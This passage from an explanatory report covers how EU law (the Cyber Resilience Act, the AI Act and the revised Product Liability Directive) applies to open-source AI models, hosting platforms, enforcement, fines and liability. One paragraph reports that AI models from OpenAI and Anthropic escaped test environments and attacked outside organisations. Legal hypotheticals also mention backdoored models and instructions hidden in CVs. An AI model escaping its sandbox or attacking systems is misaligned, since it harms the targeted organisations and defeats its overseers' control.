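A steward's duties seem too light for a rich company whose free model runs in thousands of products. The AI Act partly addresses this by excluding models with systemic risk from its open-source exemption, but the CRA has no similar threshold. Still, imposing a manufacturer's full duties might lead the company to keep the model on its own servers, where integrators could inspect much less of it.

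#### The volunteer's version

Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes the company's model to write better cover letters, uploads the result and adds a donation link. She has no duties under the CRA, but she would become a manufacturer if she gave new versions only to paying subscribers. Her training run is far too small to make her the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

She should be more careful with finished systems. If she adds an interface and describes the result as a tool for ranking job applicants, she has released a high-risk AI system and the exemption no longer applies. Arguing that a hobby is not a commercial activity may not help her, because the AI Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to an organisation for its first use and is not defined in terms of commerce. An unpaid volunteer could therefore owe the same duties as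 the recruitment company. She can mostly avoid this harsh result by publishing only the model and not offering it for recruitment.

### What model-hosting platforms owe

Most people get open models from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. Recital 20 of the CRA, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 20*, states that merely hosting products on open repositories does not count as making them available on the market. In the draft's closest example, a developer publishes a library in a public package repository and a manufacturer builds it into a product, and neither the developer nor the repository has any CRA duties.

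A platform becomes a distributor if it supplies the software itself in the course of a commercial activity, for instance by selling model downloads. It must check, among other things, that each product has its CE marking and the required documents. A platform that runs models for customers on its own servers provides an online service, which the CRA generally does not cover.

Recital 19 lists hosting software among the kinds of support that can make someone a steward. But a steward must also aim to support specific projects and keep them viable, and a site that accepts uploads from anybody does neither for most of the projects it hosts. The platform may well be the steward of its own free library for loading models.

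The CRA does not require an open platform to scan its files or remove a model with a backdoor, though Hugging Face scans uploads anyway. If attackers took over a popular developer's account and replaced a model's weights, the platform would be the obvious place to stop the damage, but hosting the model would not oblige it to warn anyone under the CRA.

### When a commercial product contains an exempt model

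The exemption covers the model but not the product, so the recruitment company still has to secure its whole program. The European Commission adds in the draft that a manufacturer does not become responsible for an open-source component's own compliance, even if the manufacturer contributes code to that component.

If a researcher finds that the original model ranks any CV containing a certain phrase first, the recruitment company must deal with the flaw in its own program and report it to the maintainer, as with any component. If the model has a steward, the steward's security policy should at least ensure that somebody reads the report, whereas a volunteer may ignore it. Most open-source projects have no steward, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act: ORC Working Group publishes first whitepaper*, so the company cannot count on help.

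The company must also share its own fix. The Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed a change in the final guidance that lets manufacturers do this through established disclosure channels instead of a prescribed format. In *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches*, Huehn asks whether the manufacturer has to license the fix and on what terms. The draft links the answer to how the manufacturer shares the fix. For a model, the company would have to check that it has the right to publish its training examples as well as its code.

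To qualify for the AI Act's exemption, the developer must publish information that the company can read, but this need not include security tests. The company still needs a written agreement with the developer, because Article 25's exception for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Nobody has explained how this should work when the developer has never heard of the company. A standard open-source licence is hardly enough, since most disclaim any obligation to help.

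#### The planned security attestation

Article 25 of the CRA (unrelated to Article 25 of the AI Act) offers a possible remedy by allowing the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for attesting that open-source software meets some or all of the CRA's requirements. Developers, users and other third parties could take part. Ten companies that use the same model, for example, might jointly pay for one good assessment instead of each doing a poor one.

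No such attestation programme exists yet. In June the European Commission told its expert group that creating one was a priority, and it was waiting for a final report from Null Point Studio. Fermigier still listed the attestation as missing in September, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a programme by early December. A programme for ordinary software would help little with an AI model unless it covered training data, backdoors and resistance to hidden instructions. If model weights are not software, the Commission might not have the power to include them.

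Companies can share the work without waiting for the attestation. Under the draft guidance, a manufacturer can pay an open-source developer to add a feature without either becoming the component's manufacturer, as long as the result is available to everyone. The same should hold for repairs, so users of the faulty model could jointly pay the volunteer to fix it. This would probably be cheaper than each retraining it separately. The Commission also plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the EU's next long-term budget, but it will come too late for products that must comply in December 2027.

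### What the open-source community objected to

The Commission's 2022 proposal alarmed many open-source developers because it left "commercial activity" vague. In *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, the Open Source Initiative argued that projects earn money in so many ways that any test of commerciality would have unintended effects on some of them. It added that even large foundations would have to hire a new department to check compliance. It wanted the law to exclude everything that happens before someone deploys the software commercially.

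ds9a.nl's *EU CRA* explains that the final compromise took unmonetised software out of the definition of commercial activity and excluded people who contribute to projects they do not control. The separate regime for stewards answers much of the objection about foundations. ITPro's *Open source advocates "cautiously optimistic" about Cyber Resilience Act* reports that Thierry Carrez of the OpenInfra Foundation was "cautiously optimistic" that the changes would reduce the risk of a worldwide chilling effect.

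The definition of open source remained controversial. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the advocacy group OpenUK, told ITPro that the wording contradicted the Commission's earlier definitions (*"Ill-informed" EU lawmakers risk blurring the definition of open source*). The Cybersecurity Coalition had feared that "openly shared" would exclude normal development practices. The Commission's final guidance eased this part of the dispute by clarifying that a company can share its code through the original project ("upstream") or with the versions built from it ("downstream"). The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* credits the guidance to years of talks between open-source groups and the Commission.

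The Cybersecurity Coalition asked that organisations giving only incidental support not count as stewards, but the Commission did not grant the request. This could matter for AI, where a company may publish dozens of experimental models and answer occasional questions about them. The CRA's definition requires "sustained" support, so the company should not count as a steward of models it has clearly abandoned. If one employee still patches a model now and then, the company will have to decide for itself whether it is a steward, and the simplest precaution is to write the security policy anyway.

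## Enforcement, fines and liability for insecure AI products

A company that sells an insecure AI product risks orders and fines from the authorities under the CRA and the AI Act. It also risks claims for compensation from people the product has harmed. Compensation depends largely on a third law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

### Who supervises an AI product

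Each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities for the CRA and, separately, for the AI Act. Article 52(14) of the CRA makes the AI Act authority responsible for enforcing both laws when a product is also a high-risk AI system, so that the same product is not inspected twice. The authority that checks the recruitment program for bias will also check its encryption. The CRA authority remains responsible for the company's email assistant because it is not high-risk.

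Dealing with a single authority is convenient for the company, but an authority chosen for its knowledge of employment or fundamental rights may have no staff who can test a server. That authority can ask a CSIRT or ENISA for technical advice, and it must cooperate with the CRA authority.

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive powers over the duties of general-purpose model providers, and its AI Office exercises those powers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus extended this to models and systems from the same corporate group, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus excludes AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I,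 some high-risk uses, and several public-sector and financial uses.

When a company builds an installed assistant on a general-purpose model it trained itself, the AI Office supervises the assistant under the AI Act and a national authority supervises it under the CRA. If the assistant is also high-risk and none of the exceptions applies, it is unclear who enforces the CRA, because its Article 52(14) refers to authorities "designated" under the AI Act, and no member state designates the AI Office.

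If the flaw is in a bought-in model, the national authority can order the recruitment company to repair its program, but it cannot enforce the model developer's duties under the AI Act. It can ask the Commission to use its own powers where necessary and proportionate.

### What the authorities have done so far

National supervision of AI is behind schedule. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to give notice of their single contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor.

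No similar count appears to exist for the CRA, whose chapter on market surveillance and article on fines apply only from 11 December 2027. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities started in September 2026, so for 15 months no CRA fine applies for breaking it. Member states could set their own penalties in the meantime.

No authority appears to have fined anyone under the CRA or the AI Act's high-risk rules, most of which do not apply yet. The first serious test of enforcement concerns general-purpose models, whose providers the Commission has been able to fine since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

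In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says formal proceedings could open in December or January, although the Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies.

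Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The CRA probably would not have applied, because a model being tested in its developer's own laboratory is not a product on the market.

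### Powers over products and models

Under the CRA, an authority that has sufficient reason to suspect that a product poses a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate it. If the product fails the evaluation, the authority sets the company a deadline to fix, withdraw or recall it. For the recruitment program, a recall might mean switching off the ranking server.

If the company does not act, the authority can ban the product from its national market and notify the other member states. If neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must take similar measures. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified. The Commission can itself order an EU-wide withdrawal, but only in urgent cases where national authorities have not taken effective measures.

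The AI Act gives authorities more power than the Cyber Resilience Act does to examine how a company made its system. They can inspect the data used to train and test a high-risk system and, if other checks are not enough, its source code. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model, order corrective measures and have the model taken off the market.

### Maximum fines

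The last column applies each maximum to a company with a worldwide annual turnover of EUR 2 billion.

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Company with EUR 2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| CRA: security requirements, manufacturers' main duties, reporting | EUR 15 million or 2.5% | EUR 50 million |
| CRA: various other duties, including those of importers and distributors | EUR 10 million or 2% | EUR 40 million |
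| CRA: misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | EUR 5 million or 1% | EUR 20 million |
| AI Act: banned practices | EUR 35 million or 7% | EUR 140 million |
| AI Act: high-risk duties, including security under Article 15 | EUR 15 million or 3% | EUR 60 million |
| AI Act: misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | EUR 7.5 million or 1% | EUR 20 million |
| AI Act: duties of general-purpose model providers | EUR 15 million or 3% | EUR 60 million |

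For a large company, the maximum fine under both laws is the higher of the two amounts. The AI Act's rules on systems set the maximum at the lower amount for small and medium-sized companies, but the CRA has no such rule. If the recruitment company has a turnover of EUR 4 million, its maximum fine for an insecure program is EUR 120,000 under the AI Act and EUR 15 million under the CRA.

A CRA fine of nearly four times the company's turnover is very unlikely, because fines must be proportionate and authorities must consider the company's size. The CRA also exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour early-warning deadline, and it exempts open-source stewards from all fines.

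Suppliers may escape the AI Act's main fines. A supplier must make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, but this duty does not appear to be among those subject to the 3% maximum fine. Each member state would therefore have to set its own penalty for a supplier that refuses.

### Whether one security failure can lead to two fines

Suppose the company with EUR 2 billion in turnover sells recruitment software that can be manipulated by instructions hidden in CVs, and the company never tested for this. The product fails Annex I of the CRA, so the company cannot rely on CRA compliance to meet Article 15 of the AI Act, and the product probably fails Article 15 as well. The maximum fines under the two laws add up to EUR 110 million.

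Neither law forbids a second fine, but both require authorities to take earlier fines into account. Under the CRA, these are fines that market surveillance authorities have already imposed on the company for a similar infringement. The AI Act also includes fines imposed under other laws for the same act or omission.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being punished twice for the same offence. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the Court of Justice considered the case of a Belgian postal company that both the postal regulator and the competition authority had fined over the same discount scheme. The court accepted that two sets of proceedings can be lawful if the laws pursue different aims, companies can foresee the overlap, the authorities coordinate closely, and the total penalty is proportionate.

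Two full fines for the same hidden instruction would be hard to defend under this test, because Article 15's cybersecurity rule and the CRA protect much the same thing and legislators wanted one assessment to cover both. The company would have a weaker defence if it had also reported the attack late or sold a program that discriminated against women, since those are separate failures. One authority will supervise most high-risk products under both laws, so it can deal with all the breaches in one decision. A data protection authority could still impose its own fine if applicants' details leaked.

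### The revised Product Liability Directive

Fines go to the state, not to the people harmed. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer if they prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction changed this to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

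#### Software, AI and their components

Recital 13 of the directive, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it as an online service, and it treats AI system providers as manufacturers. A browser-only chatbot is therefore a product for liability purposes, although the CRA, which has a long scope test, generally does not cover it. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

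The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product. A component can be an intangible item, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. This wording avoids much of the dispute over whether model weights are software, because a weights file built into a product is an intangible item either way. The wording also covers a model that an independent supplier runs on its own servers.

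#### Missing security updates

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if they could still update the product and the defect lies in its software or in the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. Januschewsky, a small developer who builds tools with AI, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that make their own software. This is plausible because many of their products are not high-risk but could still damage a customer's files.

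The directive does not itself require updates, but a maker that leaves a dangerous flaw unfixed may have to pay compensation if somebody gets hurt. This applies even to products that the CRA's rules on fixing vulnerabilities generally do not cover, such as a robot sold in January 2027.

Liability can also outlast the CRA's support period. A claim is generally possible for ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for some injuries that appear late, while support may end after five. A court would have to decide whether people can still expect security updates after the manufacturer's stated end date. That date should count in the manufacturer's favour, but less so if the manufacturer can still send an update and knows that the flaw could injure someone.

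#### Proving a defect

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider a product's ability to learn after sale and security requirements that affect safety.

The court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A CRA requirement to protect a robot's commands from manipulation could qualify, because a manipulated robot can injure people, but the requirement for a software bill of materials probably would not. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, but a declaration of conformity does not prove that a product is safe.

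Claimants with a plausible case can also ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. The risk assessments and test reports that the CRA and the AI Act require would be obvious documents to request, and a company that withholds them faces a presumption that its product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This should help people harmed by neural networks, whose errors even their makers often cannot explain.

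#### National laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith reported in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

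A directive cannot impose duties on a private company until a national law implements it. If a country misses the deadline for passing that law, injured people must rely on the old rules, which courts have to interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. They may also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

National laws will still differ in some respects once they are all in force. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might cover a backdoor that no known test could find, but it is unlikely to cover prompt injection, which the whole industry knows about. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so a manufacturer could be liable there, but not in Germany, for the same backdoor.

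### An injury caused by a bought-in model

Suppose a company sells a household robot that uses another supplier's vision model. The model cannot detect people who wear a certain printed pattern. A teenager reads about the flaw and sticks the pattern on his aunt's back as a joke. The robot runs into her, breaks her wrist and crushes her phone.

The table assumes that the aunt's country has adopted the directive.

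| Party | Duty to secure the model or robot | Can the aunt sue under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Yes, for the whole product under the CRA | Yes |
| Company that sold the model as a file | Under the CRA only if weights are software | Yes, if the model made the robot defective |
| Independent service that runs the model | None under the CRA | Yes, if the model made the robot defective and the robot needs the service |
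| Volunteer who published the model free of charge | None | No |
| EU importer of a robot made elsewhere | Must check that the robot complies | Yes, as well as the foreign maker |
| Shop | Must check the marking and documents | Only if no liable company in the EU can be found and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

Some suppliers also have duties under the AI Act, but for most models these mainly involve sharing information. The contrast is clearest for the independent service, whose supplier may have to pay for the broken wrist even though the CRA does not require it to secure the model. Liability thus gives suppliers a reason to fix dangerous flaws even when the CRA does not require it.

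The supplier's one good defence is that it is not liable if the defect comes from the robot's design rather than from the model. It could argue that no vision model recognises everyone and that the robot should have had a simple sensor to stop it before a collision. The robot maker could reply that the supplier had promised reliable detection of people.

The aunt does not have to settle that argument. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can divide the cost afterwards. The teenager's prank does not reduce what the companies owe her, although she might also sue him. The companies cannot rely on a disclaimer either. Product Law Perspective (2026) points out that a contract cannot exclude or limit liability to injured people.

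The robot maker can negotiate a contractual right to recover its costs from the supplier. If the supplier is a small software company, however, the maker may have waived that right in the contract. The maker would then bear all the costs itself, even though it could not inspect the model.

### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Someone can claim for a damaged work phone if they also use it privately, but the owner of a defective robot cannot claim for the robot itself. Only individuals can claim, so an employer whose servers fail has to rely on its contract or other national law.

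Most harm from the recruitment program falls outside these limits. If a hidden instruction makes the program reject an applicant, she loses a chance of a job, which is a purely financial loss. Ranking women lower would be discrimination, and emailing 300 applicants' details to a stranger would be a breach of privacy. Under the directive's recitals, none of these is enough for a claim by itself. The leak also does not count as lost data, because the employer still has the originals.

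The applicants may have other claims. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by unlawful processing of their data, and discrimination law may cover the biased ranking. But the applicants cannot use the directive's presumptions in these claims, so they may find it harder to prove what went wrong inside the model.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive to help with such claims by easing the burden of proof in cases about fault by AI companies and users, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates the program without giving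 the rejected applicant a right to compensation.
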